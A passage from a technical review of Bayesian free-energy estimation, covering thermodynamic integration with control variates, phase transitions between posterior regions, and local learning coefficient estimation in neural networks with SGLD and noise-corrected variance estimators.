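where P is a polynomial, ∇ is the gradient and Δ is the sum of the second derivatives. Integration by parts shows that c averages to zero, provided the density falls off fast enough at the edges of the parameter space. A uniform prior with hard edges can violate this condition. The same draws are used to fit the coefficients of P.

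If the power posterior is normal, as in the normal-mean model, log p_β is quadratic, so a quadratic P gives a quadratic c that can cancel all the variation in the energy. Oates and colleagues compared the method with ordinary thermodynamic integration on the same draws, using 51 temperatures spaced by fifth powers. The table shows their results for quadratic P and 1,000 iterations per temperature. All rows use the corrected trapezoid rule except the pine row, which uses the plain rule.

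| Problem | Measure of error | Ordinary | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression, known noise | Mean squared error of F | 0.021 | 0.0000022 |
| Radiata pine, unknown noise | Mean squared error of the log Bayes factor | 0.0079 | 0.000014 |
| Pima diabetes, logistic regression | Standard deviation of the log Bayes factor | 0.73 | 0.044 |
| Goodwin oscillator | Standard deviation of the log Bayes factor | 0.31 | 0.27 |

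In the first problem, the mean squared error fell by a factor of about 10,000. With the plain trapezoid rule, the mean squared error only halved, because the grid error remained. For the Pima models, the controlled estimates closely matched a reference value that required about 800 times as many likelihood evaluations.

The Goodwin oscillator, a model of feedback in gene expression, has a likelihood with many peaks. The 15% reduction for this model came from only ten runs and was not significant. Oates and colleagues attribute the failure to the weak correlation between c and the energy when the posterior has many peaks.

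A singular model can fall between these extremes. Take the excess loss w1²w2² with standard normal priors and ignore the noise in the data. Choosing P = w1²/2 gives

c = 1 − w1² − 2β × excess energy.

Because c averages to zero, the average excess energy must equal (1 − average of w1²)/(2β). Applying this relation to both weights and averaging the results gives an estimator with about one-ninth the variance of the energy itself at nβ = 1,000. This gain is useful but falls far short of the near-exact results for regression. Control variates also rely on each chain having converged to its power posterior, so they can't correct for a region that the chain has missed.

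### When two regions trade places

As β increases, most of the power posterior's mass can move from a region with many fairly good parameters to a region with fewer but better ones.

Suppose n = 10,000 and the parameter space has two separate regions. Region A contains the best parameters, with excess loss 0 and λ = 5. The best excess loss in region B is 0.01, but its λ is only 2. Leaving out constants and the noise in the data, the free energies of the two regions are

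F_A(β) = 5 log(nβ) and F_B(β) = 100β + 2 log(nβ).

The power posterior divides its probability between them in proportion to exp(−F_A) and exp(−F_B).

| β | F_A | F_B | Average energy in A | Average energy in B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 11.5 | 4.7 | 5,000 | 2,100 | 0.001 |
| 0.03 | 28.5 | 14.4 | 167 | 167 | 0.0000007 |
| 0.1 | 34.5 | 23.8 | 50 | 120 | 0.00002 |
| 0.2325 | 38.8 | 38.8 | 21.5 | 108.6 | 0.5 |
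| 0.3 | 40.0 | 46.0 | 16.7 | 106.7 | 0.998 |
| 1 | 46.1 | 118.4 | 5 | 102 | 1.000 |

The dominant region changes near β = 0.23, where the integrand drops by about 87, mostly between β = 0.21 and 0.26. A trapezoid interval of width Δβ that spans the drop can be wrong by up to about 87Δβ/2.

A chain that enters B at a high temperature and never leaves gives F = 118.4 instead of 46.1, an error of about 72. With 1,000 effective draws, the estimate's standard error would be only 0.4. The chain's energies also follow the Gamma law, so it gives a clean plateau with λ = 2. A clean plateau is therefore evidence that the chain has settled within some region, but that region may be the wrong one.

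Estimates of λ can be wrong even with perfect sampling. The average energy is 120 at β = 0.1 and 5 at β = 1, so the two-temperature formula gives 12.8, which isn't the λ of either region.

WBIC also fails here, because it samples at β = 1/log n ≈ 0.109, where B still dominates. The crossing stays at nβ ≈ 2,325 as n changes, so for n between about 2,300 and 23,400, A dominates the posterior while WBIC measures B. With more data, the crossing moves below 1/log n and WBIC measures A, so the failure doesn't contradict Watanabe's theorem.

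### Specific heat in a model of overlapping peaks

Satoru Tokuda, Kenji Nagata and Masato Okada found this behaviour in a model that scientists use to analyse spectra. They track the heat capacity, β² times the energy's variance, which they call the Bayesian specific heat. In their 2015 paper, *Estimating a minimum required sample size for Bayesian learning*, they had stated that this quantity tends to λ. Imai proposed it as an estimator four years later.

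Their 2015 experiment fitted a sum of two bell-shaped curves to 100 artificial data sets, each with 101 points from a true curve of the same form. As β rose, the specific heat had three flat stretches separated by sharp changes. In the first stretch, the data were too weak to determine anything. In the second, the two-curve model behaved like a single curve, and in the third, both curves were distinguishable. A model with a single curve showed only the first change.

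*Emergent limits of an indirect measurement from phase transitions of inference* (Tokuda, Nagata and Okada, 2020) studied two strongly overlapping peaks, each with three parameters (height, width and position), and averaged out the randomness of the data. It used parallel tempering at 400 temperatures, with 100,000 sweeps after burn-in. For the two-peak model, the specific heat was near 0 at first, then near 1.5, then near 3, with a local maximum between successive levels. The values 1.5 and 3 are half the number of parameters in one peak and in two peaks.

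In the middle range, the two-peak model fits the data as a single peak. The second peak can have zero height, coincide with the first or lie where it has no effect on the measurements. This is region B, with a slightly worse fit and a smaller λ. At larger β, the posterior moves to parameters that separate the peaks. Model selection began to favour two peaks near the same point, where the free energies of the one-peak and two-peak models crossed. The experiment is good evidence that such exchanges happen in ordinary singular models, but the model had only six parameters and the true curve was known.

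### Signs of a missed region

In the example with regions A and B, β² times the variance would rise to about 106 at the crossing, from levels of 2 and 5 on either side. But a sampler detects this peak only if it moves between the regions. A chain stuck in B would miss it, so a rule that places temperatures according to the measured variance would put no extra ones near the crossing.

Comparing the variance with the curve's slope can catch some of these failures. Suppose the chains up to β = 0.2 are in B and those from β = 0.3 are in A. The average energy falls by 93 between these two values of β, while the measured variances predict a fall of only about 5. If all the chains are in B, the variance and slope agree, so the comparison doesn't reveal the failure.

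Swaps between those two chains would almost always fail: with typical energies of 110 and 16.7, the acceptance probability is about 1 in 11,000. If both chains were in A, they would swap about half the time. Spacing the temperatures 0.01 apart near the crossing would raise the acceptance probability from 1 in 11,000 to about 40%.

Running the ladder in both directions is a stronger test. Suppose chains move freely between regions A and B when β is below 0.03, but never when it is above. A run that starts at the prior and cools stays in B above β = 0.03 and gives 118.4. A run that starts in A at β = 1 and heats up stays in A until β = 0.03 and gives 31.9. The gap of 86.5 shows that at least one run is badly wrong. Averaging the two doesn't remove the error, because the average is 75.2 and the true value is 46.1.

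The heating run is wrong even though its posterior sample at β = 1 is correct. Brewer and Donovan (2015), in *Fast Bayesian Inference for Exoplanet Discovery in Radial Velocity Data*, warn about this problem for a posterior made of a broad, low "slab" with a narrow, tall "spike" on top. The slab may have almost no probability at β = 1, so a chain that stays in the spike gives a good posterior sample. At some intermediate temperatures both parts have substantial probability, and a chain that stays in one of them gives the wrong average energy. They found transitions between slab and spike in data on two stars, ν Oph and Gliese 581, and say these typically occur when data contain one large effect and one subtle one.

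### What can be done about it

Adding temperatures near the crossing makes swaps easier but doesn't help the sampler find A. At β = 0.03, A has less than one millionth of the probability. A hot chain in A must pass through these temperatures to reach the cold end, so the sampler may need millions of draws before one does.

Starting the cold chains at good parameters found by an optimiser avoids the wait. But the chains near the crossing may then remain in the region where they started, which puts the drop at the wrong β. If the drop occurs at β = 0.15 instead of 0.23, the estimate of F is too low by 6.9.

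If the regions are known, it is safer to compute each region's evidence separately, including its share of the prior, and add the results. Each path can start from a reference distribution fitted to its region, so the chains never have to cross between regions. The sum still omits any undiscovered region.

Brewer and Donovan recommend nested sampling, which starts with a set of draws from the prior and repeatedly replaces the lowest-likelihood draw with a new prior draw of higher likelihood. It uses only the ranking of likelihoods, so it has no temperature at which the slab and the spike must balance. It can also be used to detect a phase transition, which the problem has if a plot of log-likelihood against the log of the prior mass above that likelihood is convex anywhere.

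The claim that phase transitions don't affect nested sampling is reasonable for a spike inside a slab, but less so for separate regions. In the example, A has only about one two-millionth of the remaining prior mass just before B starts to run out of good enough parameters. A set of a few thousand draws would probably contain none from A.

A large model also needs temperatures spaced closely enough for its λ. *Unveiling quasiparticle dynamics of topological insulators through Bayesian modelling* (Tokuda, Souma and colleagues, 2021) used parallel tempering on a model with 559 parameters to decide whether a material has an energy gap. It ran 10,000 sweeps at 128 temperatures, with the nonzero ones spaced by a factor of about 1.25, and computed the free energy by stepping-stone sampling.

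If the data constrained every parameter in the regular way, λ would be about 280. Neighbouring chains would swap only about 1% of the time, and each ratio would have a relative variance above 60,000 per draw, far too much for 10,000 sweeps. With independent draws, integrating the average energy over log β would give each step a variance of only about 0.001. The true λ may be much smaller, and a large enough difference between the models would be detectable despite the noise. In a test on a smaller synthetic image without a gap, the method gave the correct model a probability of 99.89%.

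### Plummer's tempering experiments

Plummer (2026), in *Thermodynamic Response Functions in Singular Bayesian Models*, looks for similar transitions by following other properties of the model as β changes. The starting point is an identity that holds for any function f(w) with a finite average:

dE_β[f]/dβ = −Cov_β(f, nL_n(w)).

When f is the energy, this is the rule that the slope of the integrand is minus the energy's variance. For other functions, draws from a single temperature show how fast the average of f changes there. Plummer also computes the susceptibility, β × Var_β(f), and interprets its peaks as places where the posterior reorganises.

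Plummer tests this on three singular models over a wide range of temperatures, using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a sampler guided by gradients. In a mixture of two normal distributions with means ±μ, f is |μ|. In reduced rank regression, f is the second singular value of the coefficient matrix, which shrinks towards zero as the fit approaches rank one. In a network with ten hidden units, f is the effective number of active units, calculated from the sizes of their weights. Plummer reports that the susceptibility peaks in all three models, and that the effective number of active units falls as β rises.

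A peak in the susceptibility is weak evidence of competition between regions. The variance of f is often roughly constant at small β, where the prior dominates, so the susceptibility, which is β times the variance, rises at first. It falls again if the variance later shrinks faster than 1/β. The power-law model has only one region, but its susceptibility peaks near β = 3/n, where the plateau begins, if f is the excess loss and λ = ½. The variance of the energy times β² is a better guide because it stays flat on the plateau.

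Plummer describes the mixture's posterior as settling on one of two mirror-image modes. With a symmetric prior, the exact posterior gives both modes equal probability at every β, so a chain that settles on one has failed to cross to the other. That failure is harmless here, because |μ| and the energy are the same in both modes. Plummer presents the results as plots, without a numerical test for a transition, and calls them illustrative. (The paper also prints the λ log n and log log n terms of log Z with the wrong signs.) Runs in both directions, or from several starting points, would help show whether the peaks come from competing regions, the end of the prior's influence or poor mixing.

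## How far does this carry over to trained neural networks?

Researchers estimate λ for a trained network only near the weights that training found, and almost always at a single temperature. The estimates work well in deep linear networks, where the exact values are known. For other networks the exact values are not known, so the estimates cannot be checked in this way, and some evidence suggests that the energy curves of these networks have no plateau at the temperatures people use.

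### The local free energy

A sampler can't explore the whole parameter space of a large network. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, therefore restrict the free energy to a small ball B around the trained weights w*:

F_n(B) = −log ∫_B exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw.

F_n(B) has the same expansion as F_n, with w* in place of w0 and the local learning coefficient, λ(w*), in place of λ, if w* is a local minimum of the expected loss and no equally good parameter in the ball has a smaller local coefficient. The same technical conditions also apply. A larger ball can give a lower coefficient because, as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, the coefficient of a region is the smallest of the local coefficients inside it.

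Samplers handle a hard boundary badly, so Lau and colleagues replace the ball with a Gaussian factor:

p_β(w) ∝ exp(−nβL_n(w) − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²).

A larger γ holds the weights closer to w*. The standard estimator is then

λ̂ = nβ(E_β[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = 1/log n.

This is β times the average excess energy, or equivalently a local WBIC minus the energy at w*, divided by log n.

Lau and colleagues show that the Gaussian version of the free energy has an expansion of the same form, but they only conjecture that its coefficient equals λ(w*) for suitable γ. Some condition on γ is necessary because a Gaussian is positive everywhere. If γ stays fixed while n grows, the loss eventually outweighs the Gaussian penalty, and the distribution moves to the parameters with the lowest loss anywhere.

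### Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics

Most MCMC methods need the loss on the whole data set at every step. Stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which Welling and Teh introduced in 2011, uses a small random batch instead. Each step changes the weights by

Δw = −(ε/2)[nβ∇L_batch(w) + γ(w − w*)] + √ε × standard normal noise.

The gradient moves the weights towards lower loss, the γ term pulls them back towards w*, and the noise spreads them out. With full gradients and a very small ε, the draws would follow p_β if the chain converges. Each step takes about as much computation as a step of ordinary training. But SGLD lacks the accept-or-reject step that a Metropolis sampler uses, so errors from a finite ε or a noisy gradient go uncorrected.

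### What changes for a ladder

The thermodynamic identity still holds, because the Gaussian factor doesn't depend on β. But at β = 0 the distribution is now the Gaussian, which may extend far outside the basin around w*. With γ = 1, a typical draw from it changes each weight by about 1. In a layer with 1,000 inputs, common initialisation schemes give weights of about 0.03 in size, so such a draw would make the network useless.

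The integral therefore has to start at some β1 above zero, where the draws still lie in the basin. As a rough test, the average excess loss per data point, λ/(nβ1), should be well below the loss of a network that has learned nothing. If λ = 1,000 and n = 60,000, the excess loss is 1.7 at β1 = 0.01 and 0.17 at β1 = 0.1. Guessing among ten digits gives a loss of 2.3, so β1 = 0.01 is too small.

On a plateau with multiplicity 1, integrating from β1 to β2 gives

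F(β2) − F(β1) = (β2 − β1)·nL_n(w*) + λ log(β2/β1).

This gives λ and a free energy difference, but not the full free energy. The missing part, F(β1), includes the constant that describes the basin's volume. Without that constant, we can't tell which of two basins with similar loss and λ has the lower free energy.

### Errors in the reference energy

Both the one-temperature estimate and the integral require the energy at the bottom of the basin. As with any height-based estimate, a reference that is too low by δ raises the one-temperature λ̂ by βδ. Over a window from β1 to β2, the estimate is too high by

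δ(β2 − β1)/log(β2/β1).

If n = 1,000,000 and the loss per data point is off by only 0.0001, then δ = 100 and the estimate at β = 1/log n is off by 7.2. The error is 35 over the window from β = 1/log n to 1, and 2.8 over the window from β = 1/(10 log n) to 1/log n. Fitting a line against 1/β avoids this error, but only if the points lie on the plateau.

In practice the reference loss is often too high, because training stops before it reaches a minimum. The chain then reaches lower losses than its starting point, which can make λ̂ negative.

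### Where the sampler goes wrong

A large step size spreads the draws too widely. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates the effect for an excess loss of u², where λ = ½. At a moderate step size, the estimate is 0.526 from the average energy and 0.554 from the variance. Doubling the step size raises these to 0.556 and 0.617. The error is largest in the steepest directions, and if the step is too large for any of them, the chain diverges. On a temperature ladder, the step size ε should shrink roughly like 1/β.

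Lau and colleagues suggest checking the step size by calculating how often a Metropolis sampler would have accepted the moves, and they aim for an acceptance rate of 90% to 95%. If the rate is lower, the steps should be smaller, although the paper mistakenly states the reverse.

Mini-batch gradients add noise, which acts like a higher temperature. The ratio of this noise's variance to that of the noise SGLD injects is ε(nβ)²v/(4b), where b is the batch size and v is the variance of one example's gradient with respect to a given weight. With the settings Lau and colleagues used for their largest networks, the ratio is about 0.05v. The mini-batch noise is harmless when the gradients of individual examples nearly agree, but not when v is 10 or more.

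Short chains usually make λ̂ too low. The same runs used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁸ and chains of 50,000 steps. In that time, the noise would move a weight by only about 0.03 in a flat direction, while the Gaussian with γ = 1 allows it to move by about 1. Reaching that width would take on the order of 100 million steps. Chain length therefore determined the size of the neighbourhood, and γ had almost no effect. A quadratic direction contributed its full ½ to λ̂ only if its curvature was well above 0.014.

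Noisy loss evaluations are less of a problem for the average energy than for its variance, because the noise averages out over fresh batches.

### Benchmarks with known λ

Deep linear networks can be large and still have an exact λ. For N layers of equal width d and a target of rank r, Aoyagi's theorem gives

λ ≈ r(2d − r)/2 + (d − r)²(N + 1)/(4N),

with an error of at most N/16. A ten-layer network of width 1,000 has 10 million weights. If its target has rank 250, λ is about 373,000, compared with 5 million for half the parameter count.

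Lau and colleagues tested their estimator on randomly generated deep linear networks with about 1,000 to 100 million parameters. The estimates closely followed the theoretical values at every size, including when the team first had to find the minimum by training. However, the training labels had no noise, so at the true weights the loss and its gradient were zero for every example. Real networks rarely have a known exact value to compare against, or gradients with so little noise. The theoretical values were also for the global coefficient, which is only a lower bound on the local one.

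*From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) fixed the second problem by constructing weights whose local coefficient could be calculated. It compared five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million parameters, using a million data points and β = 1/log n throughout. Each sampler had some step size at which its average error was close to zero, but with plain SGLD a significant fraction of the chains diverged at those step sizes. Two variants that adapt the step size for each weight, based on the RMSProp and Adam optimisers, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and better at ranking networks by λ.

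The ranking of the samplers depended on where they started. In smaller networks, plain SGLD underestimated λ at the most degenerate minima but was accurate at more typical ones. The RMSProp and Adam versions overestimated it at typical minima, for reasons Hitchcock and Hoogland can't explain. Two samplers with momentum did best across both kinds of minimum at this size. Someone who doesn't know λ can't tell which bias applies.

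There is also no proof that any of these chains converge. The usual proofs assume that the gradient grows at most linearly with distance, but the loss of an N-layer linear network is a polynomial of degree 2N. For such losses, earlier theorems show that a basic Langevin sampler can diverge at any step size. Hitchcock and Hoogland regard explaining the good local estimates as an open theoretical problem.

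SGLD and its RMSProp version were also tested on attention heads in a small four-layer transformer. The RMSProp version gave more consistent curves over training. When the step size was too large, it failed obviously, whereas SGLD could return a plausible but wrong estimate. The true λ for these heads is unknown, so the experiment could test stability but not accuracy.

### Correcting for noisy losses

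Imai's variance estimator needs no reference energy, which makes it attractive partway through training, when the weights aren't at a minimum. With t = nβ, the estimator is t² times the variance of the loss, so the factor of t² also magnifies mini-batch noise.

Cai's Shift-Invariant Variance Estimator (SIVE) measures this noise and subtracts it. At each set of weights w_j that the chain visits, it evaluates the loss on N independent batches. Let L̄_j be the mean of those losses and s_j² their sample variance. Then

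SIVE = t² × [sample variance of the L̄_j − average of s_j²/N].

Cai proves that, for any fixed path of weights, the expected value of SIVE is t² times the sample variance of the exact losses along that path. This holds because noise adds the average of σ_j²/N to the expected variance of the means, and s_j² is an unbiased estimate of σ_j², the true noise variance at w_j. The evaluation batches must be independent of one another and must not be used to move the chain. The result holds even if the chain hasn't converged, but SIVE is then an unbiased estimate for the wrong set of weights.

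Cai first tested SIVE on the excess losses u² and u²v², both with λ = ½. The runs used t = 10,000, N = 64 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.002. The table gives the averages over five trials.

| Estimator | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Average energy, exact reference and no noise | 0.528 | 0.398 |
| Average energy, lowest noisy loss as reference | 11.02 | 10.98 |
| Variance without correction | 6.83 | 6.68 |
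| SIVE | 0.576 | 0.431 |

The noise should add t² × 0.002²/64 = 6.25 to the uncorrected variance, which matches the table. SIVE is also close to the values it should give at this temperature, which are 0.554 for u² with the step size used and 0.425 for u²v² with exact sampling. The 0.425 is below ½ because of the multiplicity. With only two evaluations per point, SIVE averaged 1.83 on u²v², partly because Cai replaced negative estimates with zero in these tests.

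The main experiment used five small networks trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST data set. Cai ran five SGLD chains at each checkpoint, again with t = 10,000, but with N = 512 batches of 64 images. The width h of the Gaussian, equal to 1/√γ, was the root-mean-square size of the network's weights.

| Epoch | Training loss | Uncorrected variance | Share due to noise | SIVE | λ̂ from average energy, checkpoint as reference |
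|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.793 | 3,084 | 55.1% | 1,385 | −3,161 |
| 40 | 0.070 | 801 | 77.5% | 180 | 253 |
| 100 | 0.016 | 559 | 59.2% | 228 | 373 |

SIVE fell to a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 in every run, then rose by 28% to 39% by epoch 100. The uncorrected variance kept falling between epochs 40 and 100 because the noise shrank faster than SIVE grew. Cai repeated the measurement with Gaussians half, twice and four times as wide. Across all four widths, SIVE fell and then rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of run and width. Noise's share of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40 ranged from 88% for the narrowest Gaussian to 62% for the widest, so 77.5% isn't a general constant.

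These corrections are convincing, but they weren't really necessary for MNIST. Each point used 512 × 64 = 32,768 randomly chosen images, more than half of the 60,000 in the training set. Evaluating every image once would have taken less than twice as much computation and removed the noise completely. SIVE should be more useful when the data set is too large to evaluate in full.

A slope in the loss also produces variance, even with no curvature at all. If the loss near the checkpoint is a plain slope with gradient g, Cai shows that t² times the variance is

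t²h²‖g‖²,

while the estimate from the average energy is the same number with a minus sign. With t = 10,000, h = 0.03 and a gradient of length 0.1, the variance estimate is 900. This probably explains much of the contrast at epoch 1, when the loss was still falling quickly.

To check whether slopes could also explain the later rise, Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss along each path. At the original width, this shifted the average change between epochs 40 and 100 from +48 to −65, and only two of the five runs still showed a rise. Cai therefore treats SIVE during training as a measurement at a particular width, not as an estimate of λ.

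### Is there a plateau at all?

Dmitry Vaintrob's *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises a broader objection to applying Watanabe's singular learning theory (SLT). Vaintrob accepts that λ governs the free energy once n is large enough, but argues that networks have so many parameters that n may never be that large. In the worst case, the required n grows exponentially with some power of the number of parameters. The singularity must also be exact. If the network can only approximate its target, directions that would have been flat are slightly curved, and the limiting λ may be close to d/2. On this view, λ̂ is a useful thermodynamic quantity at one temperature, but not the asymptotic λ.

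One of Vaintrob's examples is approximating a weight matrix by a product of two smaller ones. The theory gives a clear prediction if some of the matrix's singular values (the sizes of its independent components) are exactly zero and the rest are well above 1/√n. In real networks, the singular values tend to fall off gradually, with no gap, and the i-th largest is roughly proportional to i^(−0.3) to i^(−0.5). Vaintrob says the theory's prediction then gets even the power law for the free energy wrong, but leaves out most of the calculation.

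A simple model shows how a plateau can disappear. Suppose a loss has 1,000 quadratic directions, with curvatures spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 down to 10⁻¹⁰, and γ = 1. A direction with curvature s contributes ½ · nβs/(nβs + 1) to λ̂, so it contributes little until nβ is close to 1/s. With a million data points, λ̂ rises from 150 at β = 0.001 to 200 at 0.01, 243 at 1/log n and 300 at 1. The true λ is 500, and λ̂ approaches this only when nβ is well above 10¹⁰.

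The limit can be just as remote in a singular network. Take 128 hidden tanh units with one input and one output, and let the true function be zero. Setting every output weight to zero suggests λ = 64, but when u is small, more of the volume with loss below u comes from parameters whose input weights are all smaller than about u^(1/46). The terms from x²³ upwards in the network's power series are then small enough automatically, and only eleven lower terms have to cancel. The volume of these parameters implies that λ is at most 260/46, or about 5.65. But u^(1/46) falls to ½ only when u is about 10⁻¹⁴, so this count is irrelevant until n is around 10¹⁴.

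We can test for a plateau at a single temperature, because

β × d(λ̂)/dβ = (λ̂ from the average energy) − (λ̂ from the variance).

The two estimates agree on a plateau, but in Cai's networks at epoch 100 they were 373 and 228. If the sampling was accurate, raising β by 10% would have raised the first estimate by about 14. Using the true minimum as the reference instead of the checkpoint would widen the gap. SIVE also rose from 70 to 894 as the Gaussian became eight times wider. Both results support Vaintrob's objection for this network, although slopes and sampling errors may have contributed to them.

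The best reply to Vaintrob's objection comes from deep linear networks, where estimates at inverse temperature 1/log n match the asymptotic λ with far fewer data points than the worst case would require. But these networks avoid the problem Vaintrob describes, because Hitchcock and Hoogland built targets whose singular values are either exactly zero or at least 0.37. Vaintrob also concedes that worst-case bounds are often too pessimistic, and sees the main question as which networks and amounts of data the theory describes.

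Another reply is that comparisons between networks don't require the asymptotic λ. Lau and colleagues found that training ResNet18, an image classifier, with higher learning rates, smaller batches or more momentum gave lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy. This pattern is real whatever λ̂ measures, as long as n, β, γ and the sampler settings are the same for all the networks compared. However, it doesn't justify substituting λ̂ for λ in the free energy formula.

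### Has anyone run a full ladder?

A search for a full temperature ladder run on a trained network found none. The benchmarks and applications above all use one temperature.

The closest thing to a second temperature is in Barajas-Solano's *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026). The network solves a heat equation by minimising how much its output violates the equation. Barajas-Solano avoided SGLD's errors by using the No-U-Turn Sampler with exact gradients on a fixed set of 256 points. After training, λ̂ was about 9.5 for every batch size, learning rate and random seed. The paper reports 20,601 parameters, but a network with the two hidden layers of 50 units it describes would have 2,751. λ̂ is far below half of either count.

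The likelihood in that study includes an assumed error size σ. Reducing σ from 1 to 0.1 multiplies the energy differences by 100, which has the same effect as raising β a hundredfold. Barajas-Solano reports that this made λ̂ only slightly larger, as expected on a plateau, but doesn't give the values. Reducing σ to 0.01 often made λ̂ negative, probably because training hadn't reached a minimum precisely enough for such a low temperature.

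Computation isn't the main obstacle to running a temperature ladder on small networks. For their transformer, Hitchcock and Hoogland estimated a head's λ̂ throughout training in about 15 minutes on one Google TPU chip. Ten temperatures would take about two and a half hours if the chains at each temperature were equally long.
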